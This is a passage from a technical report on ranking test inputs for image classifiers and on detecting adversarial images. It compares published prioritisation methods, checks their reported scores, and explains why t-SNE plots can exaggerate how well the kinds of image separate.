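Every manipulated image in these test sets is misclassified, and the normal images are supposed to be classified correctly, so a ranker that only recognises rotation would get a perfect score on the rotated set.

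A ranker that detects rotation rather than misclassification would score poorly on real rotated images. In Engstrom and colleagues' test, a CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 75.36% of images after a random rotation of up to 30 degrees. Suppose a test set contains 2,000 images like these, of which about 490 are failures, and 8,000 correctly classified upright images. A perfect rotation detector would put all 2,000 rotated images first, but its RAUC-100 would fall from 1 to about 0.25 because about three in four labels would go to images the network had classified correctly.

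Some of the rotations were easy to recognise. The highly ranked images that Chen and colleagues show include a tractor and a camel turned upside down, with blue sky at the bottom. If they rotated digits as far, some of the "failures" would also have the wrong label, because an upside-down six reads as a nine.

VGG19 classifies only about 7,008 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images correctly, too few to supply a test set with 8,000 different normal images that it gets right. Chen and colleagues don't explain where the rest came from. If they included natural failures, the set would contain well over 2,000 failures.

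The test on a mixture of all four kinds of failure gives some evidence that ActGraph learned more than how to spot manipulation. These are the average RAUC-100 scores over the four networks, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results:

| Failures used for training | ActGraph | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Rotated | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| JSMA | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.90 | 0.93 |
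| Mixture | 0.91 | 0.85 |

DeepGini averaged 0.79 on the same mixture. The first row matters most because natural failures include no manipulated images, so a ranker trained on them can't have learned to recognise manipulation. ActGraph still did better with this training than with any other.

With VGG16, ActGraph trained on natural failures scored 1.000 on the mixture but only 0.519 on the original test images, although the two sets had a similar number of correctly classified images. In the original set, these images evidently took many of the first 100 places. In the mixture, manipulated images most likely filled the top places and pushed everything else down, so the high score doesn't show that ActGraph found the natural failures. Manipulated failures may resemble natural ones in ActGraph's features but have more extreme values. Checking this explanation would require counting the natural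 failures near the top of the list, which the RAUC doesn't reveal.

### DuFP against 22 other rankings

Li and colleagues tested DuFP in 2026 on four image sets and two text sets, each in unmodified, corrupted and adversarial versions. Compared with 22 other rankings, DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second best in the other four.

Li and colleagues made the adversarial image sets by attacking every test image with one of five methods chosen at random. Three methods, FGSM, its repeated version BIM and projected gradient descent (PGD), use the gradient to alter the image within a fixed limit. The other two, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, search for a small change that is just large enough to make the model misclassify the image. Li and colleagues then combined a random half of the unmodified images with a random half of the attacked ones, so Carlini-Wagner images make up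 only about a tenth of each set.

The table shows their APFD on the adversarial sets as percentages. The last two columns give DuFP's lead over DeepGini on the other versions, in percentage points.

| Test set | DeepGini, adversarial | DuFP, adversarial | Ceiling if every attack succeeded | Lead, unmodified | Lead, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.6 | 66.8 | 73.1 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
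| CIFAR-10 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 70.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| SVHN | 50.3 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 72.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On the first three sets, DeepGini's ranking of the adversarial images was no better than a random order by this measure. DuFP led by 6 to 16 points, much more than on unmodified or corrupted images. On ImageNet-100, both methods did well and DuFP's lead was below one point.

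The highest possible score depends on how many attacks succeeded, which Li and colleagues don't report, but the ImageNet-100 scores put an upper limit on that number. The network misclassifies 11.2% of the unmodified images, which make up half of the set, so natural failures account for about 5.6% of it. If every attack had succeeded, failures would make up about 55.6% of the set, and no ranking could score above 72.2. DuFP scored 85.1, which is possible only if at most 29.9% of the images were failures. The network must therefore have classified more than half of the attacked images correctly, and Li and colleagues must have kept those images in the set.

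DeepGini's good score on ImageNet-100 is therefore weak evidence that it still ranks images well under attack. After rescaling for the lowest and highest possible APFD, the score would match DeepGini's result on unmodified images if about 17% of the adversarial set were failures. The attacks made the ranking worse if the true share was below that, and better if it was above.

The scores on the other three sets are consistent with all of the attacks succeeding or only some of them. If nearly all succeeded, DuFP came closer to a perfect ranking than its raw scores suggest. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible ranking and 1 the best, it would score 0.86 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on SVHN. DeepGini would stay close to 0.5 on all three.

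The results on corrupted clothing images need the same caution. DeepGini's APFD fell from 83.7 on the unmodified images to 54.8 on the corrupted ones, but every ranking in the comparison scored between 45 and 59 on the corrupted images. One would expect such a narrow range if the corruption made the network fail on most of the images. At a failure rate of 80%, for example, the best possible ranking would score 60 and the worst would score 40.

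DuFP did not score highest in every test. On adversarial CIFAR-10 images, PRIMA scored 56.4 and DuFP scored 55.6, but PRIMA took 48 minutes to rank the unmodified images, compared with 11 seconds for DuFP. On adversarial SVHN images, a neuron-coverage ranking scored 69.4 and DuFP scored 65.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks happened to activate rare internal states, which coverage detects.

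### A coverage ranking that works backwards

Another coverage ranking in the same comparison uses k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), which splits the range of values each neuron took in training into sections and counts the sections that a test image reaches. The ranking puts images with the highest counts first. On unmodified images from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, its APFD was about 50, the same as a random order. On the adversarial versions, its APFD fell to 26.7, 33.6 and 27.5, which is worse than random.

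Reversing a ranking changes an APFD of $a$ into $100 - a$. Reversed, these lists would score 73.3, 66.4 and 72.5, well above DuFP on all three. The Fashion-MNIST score of 73.3 is slightly above the estimated ceiling of 73.1. A difference this small could arise if a few attacks failed, or if the random half of the unmodified images contained slightly fewer failures than expected.

This is probably because an activation outside the training range falls into none of the sections, so an attacked image with many unusual activations gets a low count. On these sets, KMNC provided no useful information about natural failures but a great deal about attacked ones. This shows that a ranking can score highly by detecting manipulation.

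Reversing the list would not always improve the ranking. On the adversarial ImageNet-100 set, the original order scored 54.1 and the reverse would score 45.9. To choose the better order, a tester would need some labelled attacks on the network under test.

### What an APFD near chance can hide

A ranking can be far from random and still have an APFD of 50. Suppose half of 10,000 images are failures, and a ranking puts 2,500 of them first, then all the correctly classified images, then the other 2,500 failures. A tester who labels the first 500 images finds that all of them are failures, but the APFD is 50 because the average rank of a failure is the same as in a random order.

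DeepGini could produce such a list from a mixture of attacks. Failures with nearly tied classes would go to the front, and failures in which the network is very confident would go to the end. Liu and colleagues report results that point this way. They combined images from FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, with $\kappa = 0$ for the last. Their scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Ranking | RAUC-500 | RAUC over the whole list |
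|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.686 | 0.748 |
| DeepGini | 0.942 | 0.836 |
| NCIP | 0.944 | 0.926 |
| TDPR | 0.936 | 0.937 |

TDPR trains a ranker on how the network's predictions for each image changed during training, so, like NCIP, it uses more than the final network. The random baseline's score over the whole list implies that about two thirds of the images were failures.

In the first 500 places, DeepGini covered 82% of the distance from a random order to a perfect one. Over the whole list it covered only 35%, while NCIP covered 71%. DeepGini ranked many attacked images near the front but must have left many others near the end. The gradient attacks probably account for many of those left near the end, because they take a fixed number of steps and don't stop at the decision boundary, so they can push an image deep into the wrong class. Liu and colleagues don't break the results down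 by attack, however.

This is the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result, where DeepGini was weak at the top and strong over the whole list. The model's confidence in its wrong predictions can explain both results. DeepGini ranks Carlini-Wagner images with a small $\kappa$ slightly below the most uncertain correctly classified images, which lowers the score for the first 100 places but has little effect on the average rank. It ranks very confident failures at the end of the list, where they lower the whole-list score but don't stop other failures from filling the top.

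NCIP's gain over DeepGini also depended on the kind of image. Its whole-list RAUC was 0.010 higher than DeepGini's on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, where NCIP scored 0.952, and 0.090 higher on the attacked images.

### Fifteen metrics in 1,640 scenarios

In a broader study, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about whether the kind of image matters. They compared 15 methods of choosing inputs to label, using digits, road images for predicting steering angles, Android apps and film reviews. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Counting each combination of method, test set and number of inputs separately gives 1,640 scenarios.

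The shifted test sets are half ordinary inputs and half shifted ones. Besides corrupted and adversarial inputs, the shifts include data from another source, newer data and a change in how common each class is. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the order of the methods across the kinds of shift. In classification, DSA found the most mistakes in almost every setting and was in the statistically best group in 21 of 22, with DeepGini and entropy usually behind it.

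They also counted groups of similar mistakes, since a tester may learn less from 100 mistakes with one cause than from 20 with different causes. For images, they extracted features with a separate network, reduced them to a few dimensions and grouped the misclassified images that lay close together. Each group, or fault cluster, is supposed to represent one cause.

The table gives their results for LeNet-5 on digits, averaged over the four budgets. The average budget is 125 images, so 125 mistakes is the maximum.

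| Test set | Failure rate | Mistakes: random | Mistakes: DeepGini | Mistakes: DSA | Clusters: DeepGini | Clusters: DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.3% | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Half corrupted | 7.9% | 14.3 | 76.8 | 115.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Half from another collection | 7.2% | 9.5 | 69.0 | 119.8 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Half adversarial | 49.9% | 61.3 | 118.3 | 125.0 | 16.5 | 6.8 |

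DSA found the most mistakes in every row, followed by DeepGini, which supports the claim of stability. But the best method for finding different kinds of mistake, measured by clusters, changed with the kind of image. DSA found more clusters than DeepGini on the first three sets but fewer than half as many on the adversarial one. Even a random choice, with 61 mistakes, covered 11.3 clusters there, compared with DSA's 6.8, probably because DSA chose 125 attacked images with similar features.

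To test the clusters, Zhang and colleagues retrained a digit network on 85% of the images in one cluster. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on other clusters. The mistakes in a cluster clearly have something in common, but the 21-point gain on other clusters doesn't fit the claim that each cluster has a separate cause. They also chose the clustering methods using mistakes on unmodified data, so a cluster of attacked images may reflect the attack more than any weakness of the network.

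The mistakes DSA finds can fall into few clusters even without an adversarial attack. On unmodified film reviews classified by a transformer network, DSA found 119 mistakes in 2.5 clusters, while random selection found 18 mistakes in 3.8 clusters.

### More mistakes but no better retraining

The method that found the most mistakes was often a poor way to choose images for retraining. On the adversarial digits, retraining with DSA's choices raised accuracy by 37.0 percentage points, while a random choice raised it by 38.3, even though the network had misclassified only about half of the random images. On unmodified digits, DSA's choices raised accuracy by 0.4 points and a random choice by 1.0. Zhang and colleagues saw the largest gains with attacked inputs, since the networks had little left to learn from data like their training set.

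In some Android settings where the test set included newer apps, retraining on the inputs DSA chose lowered accuracy by 23 and 28 points, while retraining on randomly chosen inputs raised it slightly. Across all the classification settings, DSA lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points. KMNC had the largest average gain, 4.37 points, although it often found few mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues report inconsistent numbers in two of the adversarial settings. They list an accuracy of 57.28% on the adversarial Android set, which should give about 53 mistakes in a random choice of 125 apps, but they report 11. For the adversarial film reviews, the listed accuracy implies about 71 mistakes, but they report 39. The numbers for the digit set are consistent, with 61 mistakes in 125 random images and a failure rate of 49.9%.

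### Why the two comparisons can both be right

Li and colleagues found that DeepGini did no better than chance on three adversarial image sets, while Zhang and colleagues found that it remained one of the best methods. The two studies measured different parts of the ranking. Li and colleagues used APFD, which depends on the rank of every failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked at no more than 200 selected images in their main study. DeepGini found 118 mistakes in 125 images from the adversarial digit set, but that set contains almost 5,000 failures, so it needed to put only about 2% of them at the front. It could have put thousands of high-confidence failures last without changing that count.

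Methods can also keep the same order while their effectiveness changes greatly. On the digits, DeepGini found 51 times as many mistakes as a random choice on unmodified images, but only about twice as many on adversarial ones. The ratio fell because failures became common, which improved the random choice, while DeepGini couldn't find more than the maximum of 125.

Coverage is an exception to the stable order seen in both comparisons. On adversarial digits, the coverage metric KMNC found 15 mistakes while random choice found 61, in line with KMNC's backward rankings in Li and colleagues' results. On the adversarial set for the network that predicts steering angles, however, KMNC found 100 mistakes and random choice found 56.

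Li and colleagues used DSA differently from Zhang and colleagues, which explains their disagreement about surprise. Li and colleagues converted surprise into a coverage measure and favoured images that added levels of surprise not yet covered, rather than ranking images from most to least surprising. They report an APFD between 49 and 51 for this version on every image set, including the unmodified ones, but that result is little evidence about DSA as Zhang and colleagues used it.

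The results still conflict on natural failures. Zhang and colleagues found more mistakes with DSA than with DeepGini on unmodified digits, but Chen and colleagues measured a RAUC-100 of 0.160 for DSA and 0.535 for DeepGini. Liu and colleagues also found DeepGini slightly better with LeNet-5, scoring 0.720 against 0.685 for DSA over the first 500 places in the ranking. DSA's results depend on which layer supplies the activations, and the networks also differ between studies, so the combined evidence doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' advice to prefer DSA for every classifier.

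None of these comparisons shows how many natural failures each method found in a set that also contained attacks. In the adversarial digit set, natural failures should number about 66 out of almost 5,000. A ranking could put all 66 last and its overall score would barely drop.

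## What a t-SNE picture can and cannot show about separation

Chen and colleagues use t-SNE pictures to examine whether natural failures and adversarial images occupy different parts of a network's feature space, which ranking scores don't show. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours near. In the pictures, ActGraph's features separate the kinds of image better than three other sets of features do. Chen and colleagues offer this as the reason ActGraph ranks well.

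### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities, as van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) describe in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. Suppose we pick a neighbour for point $x_i$ at random, favouring nearby points according to a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$. The chance of picking $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

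The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and t-SNE adjusts the width of the bell curve around each point to match it. Perplexity is $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i$ is the entropy of the point's neighbour probabilities in bits. It works as a smooth count of neighbours, so if 30 points are equally likely to be picked and the rest have no chance, the perplexity is 30. The bell curve is narrow for points in crowded regions and wide for points in sparse ones.

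Combining the two directions gives one similarity for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points. For the drawn points $y_i$ and $y_j$, t-SNE computes similarity with a Student-t curve, which falls off more slowly than a bell curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The points start at random positions close together. t-SNE then moves them step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the similarities in the plane match those in the data:

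$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each step pulls two points together if they are too far apart for their similarity and pushes them apart if they are too close. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiply every similarity $p_{ij}$ by 4, which draws natural groups into tight clusters with empty space between them. The final picture can depend on the starting positions, because the function that t-SNE minimises has many local minima.

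### Why neighbours count for more than long distances

The loss that t-SNE minimises penalises separating close neighbours much more than drawing distant points together. In a simple example, only three pairs of points matter. Two are pairs of close neighbours with a similarity of 0.4995 each, and the third is a distant pair with a similarity of 0.001. If the picture splits one pair of neighbours, so that the similarities in the plane are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the loss is 2.76. If it draws all three pairs equally close, the loss is 0.40, about a seventh as much.

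The similarities also contain little information about long distances. Compared with a point at the centre of the bell curve, a point five widths away has a weight of about 0.000004, and one ten widths away has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Both are practically zero, so whether one group is twice as far away as another barely affects the cost function.

t-SNE uses the Student-t curve because a plane has too little room to reproduce the distances in high-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. The curve's long tail lets t-SNE draw moderately distant points much farther apart. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to 3.0 Gaussian widths in the data and about 10 units in the plane, and a similarity of 0.0001 to 4.3 widths and 100 units. If t-SNE matched these similarities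 exactly, the second gap would be 41% wider than the first in the data but ten times wider in the picture.

### ActGraph's four plots

Chen and colleagues used one VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and 200 images of each of five kinds: correctly classified, natural failures, rotated, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They made a plot for each of four feature types: the class probabilities, the last hidden layer, PRIMA's record of reactions to mutations, and ActGraph's center node features. A heat map under each plot gives the distances within and between the kinds.

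The table summarises their interpretation of the plots. The last column is the distance from natural failures to correctly classified images minus the distance from natural failures to rotated images. A positive number means the natural failures lie closer to the rotated images.

| Features | What the plot looks like | Difference in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Kinds mixed | −0.85 |
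| Last hidden layer | Kinds mixed | 1.41 |
| PRIMA | JSMA near Carlini-Wagner, natural failures near correct images | 0.61 |
| ActGraph | Most natural failures overlap rotated images, few overlap correct ones | 4.35 |

In ActGraph's plot, natural failures are 11.77 from rotated images and 16.12 from correctly classified ones. The largest distance, between a natural kind and an adversarial kind, is 40.44, which is 1.54 to 2.80 times the largest distance in each of the other plots (about 14 to 26). Distances within a kind range from 6.46 to 12.78 and are smaller than in the other plots for every kind except JSMA.

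Chen and colleagues conclude from these numbers that ActGraph distinguishes natural from adversarial images better than the other methods and should also rank natural failures better.

### A wide gap on the page can come from a narrow one in the data

All distances in the heat maps are Euclidean distances in the t-SNE plane, not in the feature space that a ranker uses. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves how different the two can be.

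Their main argument starts from a simple property of the formula for $p_{j|i}$. Add the same constant $c$ to every squared distance between two different points. Each exponential changes by the same factor:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2 + c}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{c}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big)$$

The factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. All the similarities stay the same, so t-SNE can produce the same pictures as before.

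For example, suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives a second data set with distances of 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by 0.4%. t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters for both data sets.

A standard measure of separation, the silhouette score, does register the change. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

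$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and its average over all points runs from −1 to 1. In the example it falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set with a positive silhouette score there is another with a score as close to zero as one likes and the same t-SNE solutions. They also built such an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 cells, and the two plots were hard to tell apart.

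Very small changes in the distances between points can also produce strikingly different pictures, as Bergam and colleagues found when they started from 200 equidistant points. This instability arises when all distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data. It's less of a concern for the plot of class probabilities, because a thousand points can't all be nearly equidistant in ten dimensions.

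t-SNE distorts outliers in the opposite way, by drawing them fairly close to other points. It has to do this because each point's similarities must add up to at least $1/2n$, however isolated the point is. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds separate from the ordinary transactions. An atypical failure, far from all the training images, could therefore look unremarkable in a t-SNE plot even though a distance-based score would rank it first.

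### Comparing distances between plots

The claim that ActGraph's largest distance is up to 2.80 times that of the other features compares distances across four separately fitted t-SNE plots. A unit of distance in a plot doesn't correspond to a fixed distance in the feature space, and the t-SNE objective does little to constrain the overall scale of widely spaced groups. For example, if two pairs of points are 20 and 40 units apart in a plot, the first pair is 3.99 times as similar as the second. Doubling both distances changes this ratio only to 4.00.

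Part of ActGraph's advantage doesn't depend on the scale of the plot. Its average distance between kinds is 1.12 to 1.36 times that of the other features, and their average distance within kinds is 1.28 to 1.47 times ActGraph's. Rescaling a plot doesn't change the ratio of between-kind to within-kind distance, and by these figures ActGraph's ratio is at least 1.4 times that of any other feature.

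That ratio still depends on cluster sizes, which t-SNE changes. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, that t-SNE draws at about the same size. This happens because t-SNE adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each point, which expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones.

Their test of distances resembles the ActGraph figure. They placed three clusters so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points in each cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well, while lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. None of the perplexities they tried showed it well with 200 points in each cluster, which is the number Chen and colleagues used for each kind of image.

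Chen and colleagues don't report their perplexity, starting positions or number of runs, and they show only one plot for each feature type. The figure also covers only one network, although they tested four in their ranking experiments.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that researchers frequently use t-SNE and UMAP, a related method, to study how clusters relate to one another. They draw on earlier experiments in which both methods worked well for identifying clusters but poorly for comparing distances or judging how separable clusters are. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also reports that researchers often interpret distances that the projection doesn't preserve.

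### Grouping by kind is different from finding failures

Even if the plots reproduced every distance faithfully, they would not show correctly classified images separated from all four kinds of failure, as a ranking requires. The widest gap in ActGraph's plot instead separates the two kinds of attacked image from correctly classified images, natural failures and rotated images. A tester who relied only on that gap to find failures would miss every natural failure.

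The smaller gap in the plot, between natural failures and correctly classified images, is more relevant. Both groups are unaltered, so manipulation can't explain the gap. The overlap between natural failures and rotated images also fits the idea that ActGraph's features respond to misclassification.

If this gap were as useful as it looks, ActGraph should rank natural failures better than methods whose features show no such gap. We can check this against the RAUC-100 scores for the same network.

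| Ranking | Features it uses | Natural failures | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | Class probabilities | 0.653 | 0.869 | 0.639 |
| Act | Class probabilities and last hidden layer | 0.369 | 0.893 | 0.944 |
| PRIMA | Reactions to mutations | 0.530 | 0.892 | 0.983 |
| ActGraph | Center node features | 0.519 | 0.957 | 1.000 |

DeepGini did best on natural failures even though it uses only the class probabilities, which looked mixed when plotted. PRIMA scored slightly higher than ActGraph, although PRIMA's plot placed natural failures close to correctly classified images. Over the whole list, all three methods scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

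The results for attacked images also contradict the plots. Act, a ranker trained on the two feature types that looked mixed, scored 0.944 on Carlini-Wagner images, so those features contained enough information for it to put attacks in most of the top places on its list.

One likely reason is that t-SNE groups these features by predicted class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a trained network's last layers separate them strongly. Each kind of image would then spread over ten clusters, and the plot would look mixed even if attacked and normal images were easy to separate within each cluster. Colouring the points by predicted class, or drawing a separate plot for each class, would test this explanation.

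The figure shows equal numbers of failures and correctly classified images, which also makes ranking look easier than it is. VGG16 classifies 92.04% of the test images correctly, so the full test set has 9,204 correctly classified images and 796 natural failures. If the region where failures gather contained 90% of the failures and 5% of the correctly classified images, the figure would show 180 failures and 10 correctly classified images there, which looks like a clean separation. In the full test set, the same region would contain about 716 failures and 460 correctly classified images, so 39% of the images labelled there would not be failures.

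### What the plots are good for

t-SNE does find real groups. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that it can recover well-separated clusters. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out a gap in that result, since showing that each cluster shrinks doesn't rule out that several clusters collapse into one another. The 2018 analysis closed the gap for a broad range of well-separated clusters, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge.

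These guarantees mean that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the features will appear in the plot, but a tester cannot infer from them that every cluster in the plot is well separated in the features. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) still describes the theory as poorly understood and cites evidence that t-SNE plots can show both meaningful and exaggerated clusters.

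t-SNE can separate classes well when the data are suitable. In the original experiments, it separated 6,000 handwritten digits almost perfectly by class, without using labels to place the points. A few digits landed in the wrong cluster, and van der Maaten and Hinton found that most of these were distorted and many were hard to identify. A tester could use a similar plot to pick out odd images for a person to inspect.

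In another version of the digit experiment, labelling each digit by its nearest neighbour gave an error rate of 5.13% using positions in the plane, compared with 5.75% using the original pixels. A t-SNE picture can therefore preserve useful neighbourhoods even though its distances between far-apart points are unreliable.

The proofs about exaggerated clusters undermine the claim that natural and adversarial images are far apart in ActGraph's features, but a ranker may be able to separate them without a wide gap. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the order of a point's neighbours, so a rule that classifies each image by its nearest neighbour would do equally well on the original data and on the impostor with almost no gap. Bergam and colleagues also concede that ignoring a constant may help to filter out high-dimensional noise.

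Used for exploration, the figure suggests the reasonable hypothesis that, in ActGraph's features, the neighbours of natural failures include more rotated failures than correctly classified images. The distance of 40.44 adds no evidence for this hypothesis.

### Checking separation in the features themselves

A tester can check the hypothesis about neighbours without a picture by finding each natural failure's ten nearest images in the original features and counting how many are of each kind. With 200 images of each of five kinds, chance would give about two of each. Natural failures would be well separated from correct images if they had only 0.5 correctly classified neighbours on average, but closer to them than chance predicts if they had four, whatever the plot looked like. The share of an image's neighbours that are of its own kind is called its neighbour purity.

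Average distances in the original features, or silhouette scores calculated from them, would help measure the size of the gap. Dividing the average distances by the distance within kinds makes them comparable between feature types. An average can still hide two groups. For example, an average distance of 16 could mean that all natural failures are about 16 from the correct images, or that half are at 10 and half at 22.

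The most direct test of whether a ranker could use the features is to train a classifier on some of the images and test it on the rest. Testers would repeat this for each pair of kinds, above all for natural failures and correct images. All altered copies of a photograph must stay on the same side of the split as the original, or the classifier could benefit from recognising the photograph. With 100 held-out images of each kind, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The 200 images per kind in the ActGraph figure would therefore be enough for a rough answer. The results for all four feature types would also be on the same scale.

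A t-SNE plot should be repeated with several perplexities and starting positions, because both can change the shapes it shows. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at each perplexity on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs gave an unbroken circle and three gave different broken shapes, while at 50 all five runs looked the same. When they ran it on 500 random points in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced dramatic clusters that weren't in the data.

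Repeated runs can't expose every false gap, because the impostor data sets of Bergam and colleagues have the same t-SNE solutions as the originals at every perplexity. Another check is to change the set of images. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the clusters disappeared from the picture. The new point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others, but it could take only one of the ten places in a count of ten nearest neighbours.

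All these checks need images that are missing from the ActGraph figure. If its images come from the ranking test sets, where every manipulated image is a failure, it covers three of the four combinations of alteration and result:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | Correctly classified image | Natural failure |
| Altered image | Missing | Rotated, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner failures |

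Harmless rotations and failed attacks would supply the missing comparison group, images that are altered but still classified correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attack rarely fails, but an experimenter can stop its search just before the predicted class changes. If the features of these nearly successful attacks lie among those of successful attacks, the features respond to the alteration. If they lie among those of correctly classified, unaltered images, the features respond to the misclassification.

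Comparing attacked images with images given random noise of the same size would show whether the attack's search affects the features. On CIFAR-10, the average Carlini-Wagner change of 0.33 is equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 0.006, or 1.5 of the 256 brightness levels. For JSMA, the comparison images would have the same number of randomly chosen pixels turned black or white. If the noisy images land next to the attacked ones, the features are responding to disturbed pixels rather than to the search.

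## How well detectors tell adversarial images from natural errors

A detector gives each image a score and flags it as adversarial if the score passes a threshold. To test a detector, experimenters mix adversarial images (the positives) with other images (the negatives). They usually report the ROC-AUC (AUC for short), the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative.

### What the negatives decide

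The negatives may all be images that the network classifies correctly, or they may include noisy, blurred, ambiguous or misclassified ones. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the negatives, and the detector has an AUC of $A_k$ against that kind alone, the overall AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

A rare kind of negative therefore hardly affects the score. Suppose a detector responds only to misclassification. It scores every failure above every correctly classified image, but it orders natural failures and adversarial images at random. Chen and colleagues' VGG16 network classifies 92.04% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the detector would get these results:

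| Negatives | AUC |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified images only | 1.000 |
| All unmodified test images | 0.960 |
| Natural failures only | 0.500 |

Only the last test reveals that the detector can't tell an attack from a natural failure.

Papers also differ on what counts as a positive. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) counts every misclassified image as adversarial, even an unmodified one. It therefore treats flagging a natural error as a correct detection, which this report counts as a false alarm.

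### Noise of the same size

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used two scores to compare attacked images with images given equally large random noise. Their density score closely resembles likelihood-based surprise adequacy, except that a low value marks an unusual image. For the uncertainty score, they ran each image through the network 50 times, using dropout to switch off randomly chosen neurons each time, and measured how much the output varied. Their detector combined both scores.

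They attacked only images that the network classified correctly, and made an equal number of noisy images for each attack. To match JSMA and the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the number of changed pixels, they set as many randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value as the attack had changed. To match the gradient attacks, they added Gaussian noise with the same average $L_2$ size as the attack's changes.

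Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used similar controls with a different score. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions an image's neighbours spread over. If points are evenly spread in a plane, doubling the radius of a circle brings in four times as many of them, while in three dimensions doubling the radius of a ball brings in eight times as many. LID estimates the number of dimensions from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

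$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, and three at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have high LID because natural images occupy relatively few dimensions, while an attack can change every pixel and move the image in other directions. They computed LID in every layer and trained a detector on these values.

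The table shows both groups' results on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of percentages compare attacked images with Feinman and colleagues' noisy ones. BIM-A stops when the predicted class changes, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps.

| Attack | More uncertain than noisy image | Lower density than noisy image | AUC, density and uncertainty | AUC, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 68.2% | 69.6% | 0.722 | 0.824 |
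| BIM-A | 83.3% | 76.8% | 0.811 | 0.825 |
| BIM-B | 3.6% | 99.1% | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| JSMA | 87.4% | 89.6% | 0.915 | 0.959 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 88.2% | 90.4% | 0.922 | 0.989 |

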